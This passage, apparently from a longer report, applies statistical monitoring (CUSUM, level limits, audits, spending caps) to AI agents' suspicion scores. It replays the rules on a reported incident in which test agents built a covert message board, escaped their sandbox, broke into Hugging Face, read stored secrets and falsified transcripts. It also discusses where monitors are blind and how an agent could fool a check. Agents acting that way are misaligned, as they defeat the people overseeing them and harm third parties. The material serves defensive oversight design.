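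The runs test would work fairly well on suspicion scores, even skewed ones, because it uses only whether each score is higher or lower than the last. It would still need adjusting for repeated round numbers and for dependence between scores. The symmetry test wouldn't carry over directly, because harmless suspicion scores are skewed. Neither test replaces a CUSUM. The runs test, for example, could easily miss a slow climb with ordinary random variation around it, because such a climb has almost the normal number of runs.

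### Audits and limits that don't depend on the scores

Random audits can catch an agent whose harmful actions look entirely normal to the monitor, if reviewers recognize the harm. But if reviewers audit 10 out of a million daily sessions, an agent will complete about 100,000 sessions, on average, before one of them is audited.

Audits are much more useful when they are concentrated on sessions that could do serious harm. If only 1,000 of the daily sessions can change production code or move money, 10 audits a day cover 1 percent of them, and an agent gets through about 100 such sessions before an audit. More generally, the designer can make the chance of an audit proportional to the harm a session could do. The average potential harm before an audit is then the same however the agent spreads its misbehavior across sessions. The estimate of potential harm has to come from the agent's permissions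 and the systems it can reach, because using a suspicion score would bring back the monitor's blind spots.

Repairing damage also limits harm, even if no one identifies the agent responsible. Murguia and Ruths could bound the lasting error because their plant was stable, so the effect of each false reading faded. Urbina and colleagues found that the harm from a stealthy attack depended on the plant's control algorithm as well as its detector. Testing code, reconciling accounts and restoring from backups could similarly limit the harm from AI agents.

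Suppose such routines repair 1 percent of the existing damage in the time an agent takes to produce one score. Damage from a constant excess of 0.1 can then never exceed 10 units, even if the monitor never raises an alarm. For the CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and an interval of 20,000, the maximum damage at any one time falls from about 520 units to about 33. Repair is most effective against slow harm, which escalation rules catch last. It does nothing about data that has already leaked, and little about money that has left the company.

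For irreversible harm, the designer can limit what an agent may do before a person approves more. If an agent can transfer at most $10,000 between approvals, its undetected theft can't exceed $10,000 per approval period, whatever scores the monitor gives. This works like a cumulative rule that adds up money instead of suspicion scores, so it avoids the noise in the scores and the uncertainty about how they relate to harm. The limit has to cover all the accounts and sub-agents the agent can use, or the agent can get around it by splitting transfers among them.

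These approvals use the same audit budget as alarms. If 1,000 agents each reach their limit once a month, reviewers get about 33 approval requests a day, or two thirds of a daily budget of 50. Doubling the limit roughly halves the number of requests but doubles the possible loss. A reviewer who approves every request without checking the earlier transfers effectively removes the limit.

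## Combining the rules and choosing a response to each alarm

A CUSUM limits slow harm much better than a level rule does, but it reacts later to a flagrant act. A designer can run both on the same stream and escalate when either raises an alarm. This causes some extra false alarms, but the reviewer learns which rule raised the alarm, which is a clue to the kind of problem to look for.

### A level limit on top of a CUSUM

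The statistician James Lucas evaluated this combination in 1982 under the name Shewhart-CUSUM. Adding the level limit detects large shifts faster. The combination performed about as well as the parabolic CUSUM, a more elaborate chart that has to store several past observations. Lucas thought needing less storage mattered most to people who run many charts at once. A company with thousands of agents would be in that position.

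Two rules that each give a false alarm every 741 scores could together give one every 371. The general formula is

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂,

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the separate false-alarm intervals. Riaz, Abbas and Does (2011), in *Improving the Performance of CUSUM Charts*, use it to join the upper and lower halves of a two-sided CUSUM. For a level rule and a CUSUM it is slightly pessimistic, since their alarms overlap.

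To get back to 741, the designer raises the thresholds, and the level limit can take most of the increase. A limit of 3.5 gives a false alarm only every 4,300 scores. That leaves the CUSUM an interval of about 895, so its threshold rises just a little, from 4.77 to 4.95. With bell-curve scores, all three rules in this table have a false-alarm interval of about 741:

| Lasting shift | Level rule, threshold 3 | CUSUM, threshold 4.77 | Both, thresholds 3.5 and 4.95 |
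|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 161 | 35 | 37 |
| 1 | 44 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Suppose one agent scores 0.2, −0.5 and then 4.1. The monitor escalates at once because 4.1 is above the level limit of 3.5, even though the CUSUM total is only 3.6. Another agent scores 1.4, 1.8, 0.9, 2.0 and 1.5. These scores are all well below the level limit, but the monitor escalates at the fifth because the CUSUM total has reached 5.1.

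Other fields use the combination for the same reason. *A combined Shewhart-CUSUM procedure with application to groundwater monitoring* describes how the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, introduced it to catch both abrupt changes and trends in pollution, with each well serving as its own baseline. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for a statistics program, gives an example using can weights, where the CUSUM rule catches a shift that the level rule misses. The thresholds in that example give a false alarm every 111 observations, which would be far too often for an agent monitor.

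The benefit shrinks if harmless scores have a long upper tail. With exponential scores, a level limit of 3.5 gives a false alarm every 90 scores, and the limit must rise to 7.4 to restore the interval to 4,300 scores. The CUSUM's threshold is then about 7.6, so a single score of about 8 sets it off anyway and the level limit adds almost nothing. A designer in this position would do better to set a lower threshold for actions that can do serious damage.

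Running the rules side by side also seems to work better than feeding one into the other. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) examines a chart that smooths the observations with an EWMA and then runs a CUSUM on the result. The plain CUSUM was substantially better for medium and large shifts, while the combined chart was slightly better only for very small shifts that were present from the start.

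### Why a session average fails

Some designers would rather have one number per session, and the obvious choice is the average score. But a session that scores 0.5 at every step averages 0.5 whether it has two steps or two hundred. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that giving later steps more weight doesn't help. If every score is *s*, then

Σ*wᵢs* / Σ*wᵢ* = *s*

for any weights *w*. More generally, an average can't exceed the highest score in it, so persistent mild suspicion never reaches a threshold set above its level. Corll tried a weighted average on nine handwritten attack conversations. Five of them looked suspicious at every turn, yet scored only 0.3 to 0.5 against a threshold of 0.7.

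The average doesn't reflect the number of scores. Multiplying it by the square root of that number accounts for this, but a long harmless opening can still hide a later rise. If 200 normal scores precede 20 with a mean of 1, the whole session is only about 1.3 standard deviations above normal, while a CUSUM total would have risen by about 10 over the last 20 scores.

Corll's replacement is for a firewall between an application and a language model, which has no time to call a second model. It searches each message for suspicious phrases in several categories, such as telling the model to switch to an unrestricted mode or claiming that an administrator has approved something. Each category has a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, and a turn's score is the sum of the weights it matches, up to 1. The conversation's score is then

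peak + 0.45 × (share of turns that match) + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1) + bonuses,

also capped at 1. The peak is the highest turn score. One bonus adds 0.2 when scores rise over at least three turns in a row, and another adds 0.7 when the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The firewall blocks the request at 0.7.

If four turns score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, and the two matches are in different categories, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.875, so the firewall blocks the request. The weighted average would have been 0.23.

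In the formula, the peak is a level rule, the bonus for rising scores is a change rule, and the share of matching turns is a weak substitute for a cumulative rule. Because the share is an average, forty matching turns out of forty count no more than four out of four, and harmless turns at the start lower it. A CUSUM of the turn scores would avoid both problems.

In Corll's test, the formula caught 534 of 588 attack conversations (90.8 percent) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 benign ones (1.20 percent). Of the 54 attacks it missed, 39 matched only one low-weight category and 15 had harmless opening turns that diluted the share. The false positives were mostly role play, fiction and ordinary talk about what AI can do.

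The 90.8 percent figure is somewhat suspect. Nearly all the attacks were synthetic: Corll took sentences from a public collection of adversarial prompts, sorted into the same categories the patterns look for, and assembled them into conversations. Catching them mostly tests the arithmetic, not whether real attackers use such phrases. The attacks were also so similar that raising the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.4 pushed a whole group of them over the threshold together, and the share caught jumped from 77.4 to 89.8 percent. Corll reports tuning on separate data, but the tuning chart lists the same numbers of conversations as the final test, so the two sets may not have been separate.

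About 5.5 percent of the test conversations were attacks, and 81.5 percent of the flags were correct. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 7 percent of the flags would be correct.

The formula caught no attacks in two other collections, where the attacks use innocuous language. On one of these, SafeMTData, SafeDream, the system that accumulates log-odds from a model's activations, had an AUC of 0.915 in tests by Yan and colleagues. Pattern matching gives such attacks a score of zero, so no rule for combining scores can detect them, and the remedy is a monitor that scores meaning instead.

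The attackers in all these tests were also human users, and an agent that sabotages its task has no reason to write these phrases. The formula is deliberately lenient toward a single suspicious turn. Corll labeled 60 conversations with one isolated match as benign, and the formula let all 60 through. That is sensible for chat, but an agent with access to a database may need only one step to do harm.

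### Matching the response to the alarm

| Alarm | First response | Cost if the alarm is false | Result of a wrong response if it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score on an irreversible action | Pause the action until someone checks it | Minutes of delay | The damage happens while the case waits in a queue |
| Sudden rise | Compare the steps just before and after it | Reading a few steps | A restart runs into the same cause again |
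| High running total | Read everything since the total was last zero | Hours of reading | A reviewer sees one mild session and clears the agent |

A pause is worthwhile when the chance of misbehavior times the loss exceeds the cost of waiting. If a pause costs $50 and a deleted database costs $500,000, the company should pause whenever the chance of misbehavior is above one in 10,000. For an edit that costs $200 to undo, the break-even chance is one in four, so it is usually better to let the agent continue and review the edit later.

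Irreversible actions therefore justify a lower threshold. If agents take 1,000 of them a day, a threshold of 2 causes about 23 false pauses and stops 84 percent of actions whose scores average 3, while a threshold of 3 stops only half of those actions. The monitor has to score irreversible actions before they run, so a company that otherwise monitors offline needs a live check for them.

When suspicion jumps, the cause is probably something that happened just before. The reviewer can check what the agent had just read and whether it had received new instructions, tools or credentials. If a web page contained hidden instructions, the company can block the page and restart the agent from a point before it read them.

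Dubey tested restarts on 55 agent runs that had failed because of honest mistakes. Rolling back to the last step that gathered facts and trying again fixed 16 percent of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving the right values, raised this to 45 percent. Giving the right values as well did no better, at 36 percent. If a company suspects sabotage, it should keep such details from the agent, since they would reveal what the monitor checks.

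Retrying also works for only some failures. In a smaller live test of 25 runs, it fixed four out of five cases where the agent had abandoned its goal, but it didn't help with loops or cascades of tool errors, because the new attempt ran into the same broken tool. The useful response to those failures was to stop the run, which ended loops after 10 steps instead of 30.

A cumulative alarm rarely requires an emergency stop, because the agent's next action is probably no worse than its last fifty. Suspending its access to irreversible actions during the review is a reasonable precaution. Reading only the session that triggered the alarm is a more serious mistake than stopping the agent unnecessarily. That session might score 1.5, which one harmless session in 15 exceeds, and a reviewer who saw nothing else would very likely clear it. If the agent's scores average 0.5 above normal, the CUSUM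 will then take about 35 more scores to raise another alarm, and the agent will do about 18 more units of harm in the meantime.

Reading the whole run takes far longer. At ten minutes per transcript, 35 sessions take almost six hours. A budget of 50 reviews a day should therefore count transcripts instead of alarms, or a few cumulative cases will use up time the designer set aside for the level rule. Reviewers may settle some cases early by starting with the highest-scoring sessions in the run.

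### After a reviewer clears an alarm

Clearing a CUSUM's alarm leaves its total above the threshold, so the designer has to decide whether to keep the total, reset it to zero or lower it. A level rule doesn't require this decision because it doesn't use past scores.

Keeping the total after an alarm causes repeated alarms. A false alarm typically leaves the total at about 5.5, above the threshold of 4.77. The next harmless score then has a 59 percent chance of raising another alarm, and on average about three more alarms follow the first before the total falls well below the threshold. Fifty false alarms a day would become 200, most of them about agents that someone had just cleared.

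A full reset goes too far the other way, because it treats the reviewer as infallible. With an allowance of 0.5, the total is roughly the logarithm of how much better misbehavior explains the recent scores than normal work does. A reviewer's verdict is another piece of evidence on the same scale. Suppose reviewers recognize 80 percent of real misbehavior and correctly clear 95 percent of harmless cases. A decision to clear then has a probability of 0.2 if the agent is misbehaving and 0.95 if it isn't, so it should change the total by

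log(0.2/0.95) = −1.56,

from 5.5 to about 3.9. If reviewers recognized 99 percent of misbehavior, the change would be −4.55 and the total would fall to about 1. Only reviewers who almost never miss anything justify a reset to zero. A company can estimate their miss rate from the synthetic attacks it mixes into their work.

From 3.9, a harmless agent still has about a 24 percent chance of another alarm before its total reaches zero. A company that finds this too high could lower the total to half the threshold instead, which cuts the chance to about 5 percent. If the reviewer was wrong, the next alarm still comes sooner than after a full reset:

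| True average score | Delay after a reset to zero | Delay after lowering to half the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 26 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |

The second alarm should go to a different reviewer, or to the same one with different evidence, because a reviewer who missed the problem once may well miss it again.

These figures apply when the reviewer found nothing wrong but no explanation either. If the reviewer finds an innocent cause, such as a new assignment in security testing, the scores it explains are no longer evidence and can be subtracted from the total. The baseline also has to change, or the alarms will continue no matter how often someone resets the total.

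The company should count each agent's cleared alarms, whatever it does with the total. A harmless agent that averages one false alarm every 741 scores has about four in 3,000 scores, and fewer than one in 100 such agents has ten or more. An agent with ten cleared alarms in that span therefore deserves a closer look, even if each decision to clear one seemed reasonable.

After confirmed misbehavior, the monitor should have a head start when the stream restarts. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) gives an example in which the data was off target from the beginning. With a head start, the EWMA raised an alarm at the third observation instead of the sixth.

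### A cheaper check in the intermediate zone

The monitor can use two thresholds for the total. Crossing the lower one starts a check that takes less effort than human review, such as having a language model read the sessions behind the total. If the total also crosses the upper threshold, the case goes to a person regardless of the check's result.

The check has to bring in new evidence, because an intermediate zone based only on the CUSUM is hardly worth adding. Riaz and colleagues tried such a zone, raising an alarm after two consecutive totals fell in it. At a false-alarm interval of 168, one of their better settings cut the delay for a shift of 0.5 from 26.6 observations to 25.3, but slightly lengthened the delay for a shift of 2.

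How much a real check helps depends on its accuracy. Dubey first simulated one that caught 90 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 2 percent of healthy cases. Calling it only when a lightweight monitor raised an alarm kept 82 percent of the detections from checking every step, with 8 percent of the calls. Dubey then measured a real model as the check, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind current models. It caught 55 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 5 percent of healthy cases. With those rates, the share of detections kept fell to 43 percent.

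With a budget of 50 reviews per million scores, a plain CUSUM takes about 16 scores on average to detect a shift of 1. If 25 of those reviews go to the upper threshold and 25 to cases that the check passes on for review, the weaker of the same two checks shortens the average delay only to about 15 scores, while the better one shortens it to about 11. Neither check has to run more than about 1,250 times a day.

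An agent might be able to fool the check every time. The upper threshold would still limit the harm, but because it now gets only half the reviews, the worst case rises from about 520 units to about 950. Giving the upper threshold 40 of the 50 reviews lowers the worst case to about 630. If the check could also cancel alarms from the upper threshold, the harm would have no limit, so the check should be able to speed up escalations but not block them.

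The check should also weigh innocent explanations. When Yan and colleagues had SafeDream simulate only hostile continuations, instead of comparing them with harmless ones, the false alarm rate rose from 7.9 to 25.6 percent. A language model asked only to look for sabotage would probably raise more false alarms too.

A check that runs only inside the zone misses every case where the total stays low. Dubey's judge model caught all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal but only 18 percent of the cases with corrupted data. On the same runs, the lightweight monitor caught all the cases with corrupted data. Also running the check on a small random sample of sessions outside the zone would let it find some of what the monitor misses.

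## Testing the rules on records of past incidents

A company that has kept its suspicion scores can apply a rule to the records of a past incident and see when the monitor would have escalated. This takes little effort, but a careless test makes almost any rule look good.

### How to replay a rule

Before anyone opens the incident's records, the designer should write down every choice in the rule: the version of the monitor, what counts as one stream, the baseline, the allowance and the thresholds. If the designer instead tries 20 rules, each with an independent 5 percent chance of raising an alarm by chance in the weeks before the harm, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will seem to have predicted the incident.

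The replay then goes through the records date by date and uses only what the company had at the time. This rules out a baseline averaged over the whole year, because it would include scores from after the incident. A log entry that arrived three days late counts only from the day it arrived. The monitor is the hardest part to restore to its earlier state. Staff who have studied an incident tend to rewrite the monitor's instructions to fit it, and a language model trained since then may have news reports about the incident in its training data. Scores stored at the time are therefore much better evidence than new scores for old transcripts.

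The designer also has to run the same frozen rule on comparable innocent records, since a rule that escalated every session would have caught every incident. Comparable records come from the same period and from work of similar difficulty and length. The replay should show both when the rule would have escalated the incident and how much review work it would have created. For example, the rule might escalate nine days before the harm but also escalate 40 innocent streams in the same month.

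A replay can't show directly how much harm an earlier alarm would have prevented, because the records only show what happened without a response to that alarm. Even after a real alarm, a fall in the scores is weak evidence that the response worked. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* looked at CUSUM alerts about unusually high death rates in English hospitals. The relative risk of death was 38 percent lower a month after an alert, but most of the decrease came in the period that the researchers had allowed for hospitals to receive the alert letter and make changes. They estimated that chance alone could have caused one alert in five. When a score crosses a threshold partly by chance, it will usually fall afterwards even if nobody responds.

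### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has an unusually detailed public timeline, most of it in OpenAI's technical report. The agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another, but they shared access to an internal store of software packages. In May, agents in training runs had started using this store as a message board.

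| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A security tool reported scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
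| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity made the package store unavailable, and an alert followed the next day | Staff found that someone had gained administrator access, then took the store offline and rebuilt it. Security tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store | Staff began stopping the runs that day and connected them to Hugging Face on July 20 |

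The agents set up a new board on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. The late-May observation came more than six weeks before the break-in began, the June 27 alert two weeks before, and the July 5 incident six days before.

In each case somebody noticed something real early on, but people failed to pass on the information or to act on it fully. A lower threshold would not have fixed those failures. The late-May observation didn't reach the people who later needed it. On June 27, responders understood a good part of what was going on but let it continue. They had also identified the message board, yet the leaders in charge on July 5 still didn't know about it, so the same finding got lost twice. The July 5 response was incomplete. Staff closed the known security holes, and the rebuild happened to wipe the board, but the agents still had the same habits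 and the same unsolved tasks.

The clearest failure of detection came between July 8 and July 13, when no alert led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion. The alert on July 19, six days after that intrusion ended, concerned activity against OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it.

Even after the alert came at 12:03 UTC, staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of a machine outside their test environment. A replay that counted harm only up to the alert would leave this out.

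### What each rule would have needed

A level rule would not have needed a low threshold to catch the forbidden internet access in May or the takeover of administrator rights in June, because both are conspicuous acts. It would have needed a monitor that read these runs, which OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not do, and a score that distinguishes attacking the assigned target from attacking anything else. According to OpenAI, the safety classifiers on its public products would have flagged the agents' high-risk output on ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym requires agents to write exploits, so harmless runs would presumably have set off the same classifiers.

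A change rule on individual agents would have been of little use, because each agent was new and had no history to compare against. The package store itself would have been a better stream to monitor. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the main board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of its first message on July 8. A rule that counted unusual entries in the store would have detected a jump from almost none to hundreds an hour, about two days before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. But somebody would have had to think of monitoring the store beforehand, which is much easier to suggest in hindsight.

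A cumulative rule might have triggered an escalation earliest, during training. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and found that agents probed their surroundings beyond the limits of the task more often as the run went on. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious forms of it, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

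Because the overall rate was flat, a CUSUM on the number of unauthorized messages would have accumulated almost nothing. Suppose one agent run in 1,000 communicates without permission throughout training, and the serious share of those cases grows from 1 to 20 percent. The count doesn't change, but if a mild case scores 1 and a serious one scores 10, the average score per case rises from 1.09 to 2.8.

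Probing would have been easier to track with a running total. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 agent runs from training each day and normally finds two with serious probing. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling to four adds log(4/2), or 0.69, to its total for every case and subtracts 2 every day. If the cases occur independently, a threshold of log(1,000), or 6.9, keeps false alarms at least 1,000 days apart on average. After a doubling, the total rises by about 0.77 a day and crosses the threshold in roughly nine days. If the rate rises to eight cases a day, the total crosses it in about two days. The normal rate has to come from a fixed reference, such as an earlier model's training.

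It is unknown whether any of this would have worked on the real data. OpenAI found the rising rates after the incident, using its latest monitors, which it had improved to catch these kinds of behavior. It published the rates as graphs, and no series of scores suitable for a real replay is known to be public.

The designer could also have applied a cumulative rule to the signals themselves. Suppose reports of agents misusing the package store normally come once every 100 days and turn out to be harmless. Three reports within the 41 days from May 26 to July 5 would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The designer would have had to group the reports by the service they shared, because the message board began in training runs and the June alert came from a test.

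OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but it doesn't come from a fair replay, because the company had improved the monitor with this incident in mind and doesn't report how many pages innocent runs would have caused. An earlier page is also of little use by itself, since the June 27 alert gave two weeks' notice and the break-in still happened.

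The new rule for responders probably matters more. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe. The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, because any severe alert that responders can't rule out within 30 minutes stops somebody's work.

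Choosing innocent runs for comparison would take care. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that used more reasoning also joined the board more often. If the innocent runs were mostly short sessions on solvable tasks, a rule could seem to detect the conspiracy when it was only detecting long sessions on hard problems.

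Outsiders could not have filled these gaps. METR's investigation left out the incidents during training and OpenAI's own response, and nearly all the transcripts it read dated from July 7 or later. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of those transcripts. A company that wants to test its rules on past incidents should keep a copy of the logs where agents can't write to it.

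### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was a family doctor in the north of England who murdered patients, mostly older women, for more than 20 years before the police arrested him in 1998. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. It also asked statisticians whether the death rate among his patients could have revealed the murders.

*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes the results of a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test, which Spiegelhalter and three colleagues had applied in 2003. The test compares the number of deaths among a doctor's patients with the number expected. It suggested that Shipman could have been detected at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. His 65th victim died just afterwards, in January 1986, so about three quarters of the murders were still to come.

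This detection was only theoretical, because death rates for individual family doctors were not available at the time. Researchers could later reconstruct them only from 1993 onwards.

The excess of deaths was a very good measure of the harm Shipman did. A separate analysis compared the death certificates he signed for patients who died at home or in his practice with those signed by other local doctors. The estimate for patients aged 65 or over was 224 excess deaths, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry later confirmed. Few suspicion scores for AI agents are likely to track harm so closely.

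The inquiry also commissioned a trial on the records that existed. Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, ran CUSUMs on the yearly deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. They converted each doctor's death rate to a standardized score, adjusted for patients' ages and for unrecorded differences between doctors. The last column below uses the share of other doctors flagged to estimate how many of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would be flagged.

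| Rise the chart was designed to detect | Doctors flagged, including Shipman | Other doctors flagged | Equivalent for 27,000 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 33 | 32 | about 860 |
| 4 standard deviations | 12 | 11 | about 300 |

The more sensitive chart had an estimated 97 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The other chart used an alarm threshold of 3. Both flagged Shipman, but a national system would have had to investigate hundreds of doctors over seven years to find one murderer.

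The 11 other doctors on the shorter list were probably not there by chance. If the chart's allowance was 2, half of the rise it was designed to detect, and scores in normal practice followed a bell curve, the chance of any false alarm among all 1,009 doctors in seven years would have been around 1 percent or less. The investigation found that many of these doctors' patients had died in care homes, which likely explains their high death rates. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after the adjustment for age. The false alarms thus came from real differences that the baseline didn't capture. Running the rule on other doctors' records revealed these alarms, which no formula for the false-alarm interval would have predicted.

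The choice of allowance also affects how early a chart can raise an alarm. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports that Shipman had about ten excess deaths a year in the early 1990s, a standardized score of 1.7, and nearly 40 in 1998, a score of 6.6. A CUSUM with an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 3 would take about five years on average to detect a mean score of 1.7, by Siegmund's formula, and about 50 excess deaths would occur in that time. With an allowance of 2 it would take almost 50 years, because 1.7 is below the allowance. A score of 6.6 would set off either chart within a year. The less sensitive chart therefore probably detected Shipman only because the killing had accelerated.

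### Records, baselines and speed in the two cases

In both cases the evidence existed before anyone put it together. For Shipman, the deaths and the doctors were in different datasets. Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003) describes how researchers linked deaths in the national register with practices' lists of patients. At OpenAI, different teams held the evidence and had not combined it. That should be easier to fix, since it needs a shared list of open concerns about each model and each shared service, and no new data.

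Linkage can also get worse over time. When Spiegelhalter and Best wrote, there were plans to register patients with a practice instead of an individual doctor. One doctor's excess deaths would then be mixed with the ordinary deaths among colleagues' patients, just as averaging over a whole model version dilutes one agent's suspicious sessions.

Shipman's baseline came from other doctors, and one murderer could hardly change their average. At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents used the board, so a baseline from other agents in the same test could have included much of the misbehavior. The baseline would have to come from earlier models on the same tasks.

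The cases differ most in speed. A typical CUSUM takes about ten scores to detect a shift of 1. Yearly scores would take a decade to collect, which in Shipman's case could mean a hundred deaths or more. Daily scores would cut the delay to ten days, but the agents went from their first message on the new board to Hugging Face's servers in under three days. Against agents that fast, the monitor would need a score at least every few hours, and the response would also have to come within hours.

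People also struggled to act on warnings about Shipman. The Shipman Inquiry examined a police investigation in March and April 1998 that followed another doctor's concerns and ended without an arrest. Shipman killed eight people that March. A chart showing years of excess deaths might have made the police take the concerns more seriously, but it would not have proved murder. Spiegelhalter and Best thought monitoring was feasible with good data, but only as a screening tool, with each signal followed by a cautious investigation in several stages.

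Both cases provide little evidence about an agent that adapts to the rule. Nobody was monitoring Shipman's death rates, so he had no threshold to stay under. OpenAI's agents did try to deceive the automated grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Neither case tests the bounds on undetected harm.

Both cases are also famous because the harm was large and eventually became public, so they can't show how often similar early signs lead to no harm, or how many less visible incidents a rule would miss. Even if the two were a random sample and a rule caught both, the designer could be 95 percent confident only that it catches more than 22 percent of such incidents. To show a rate above 80 percent with the same confidence, the rule would have to catch 14 incidents out of 14. Most companies will have fewer serious incidents than that, so they should also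 save records of minor incidents and near misses, and choose which ones to replay before looking at the scores.
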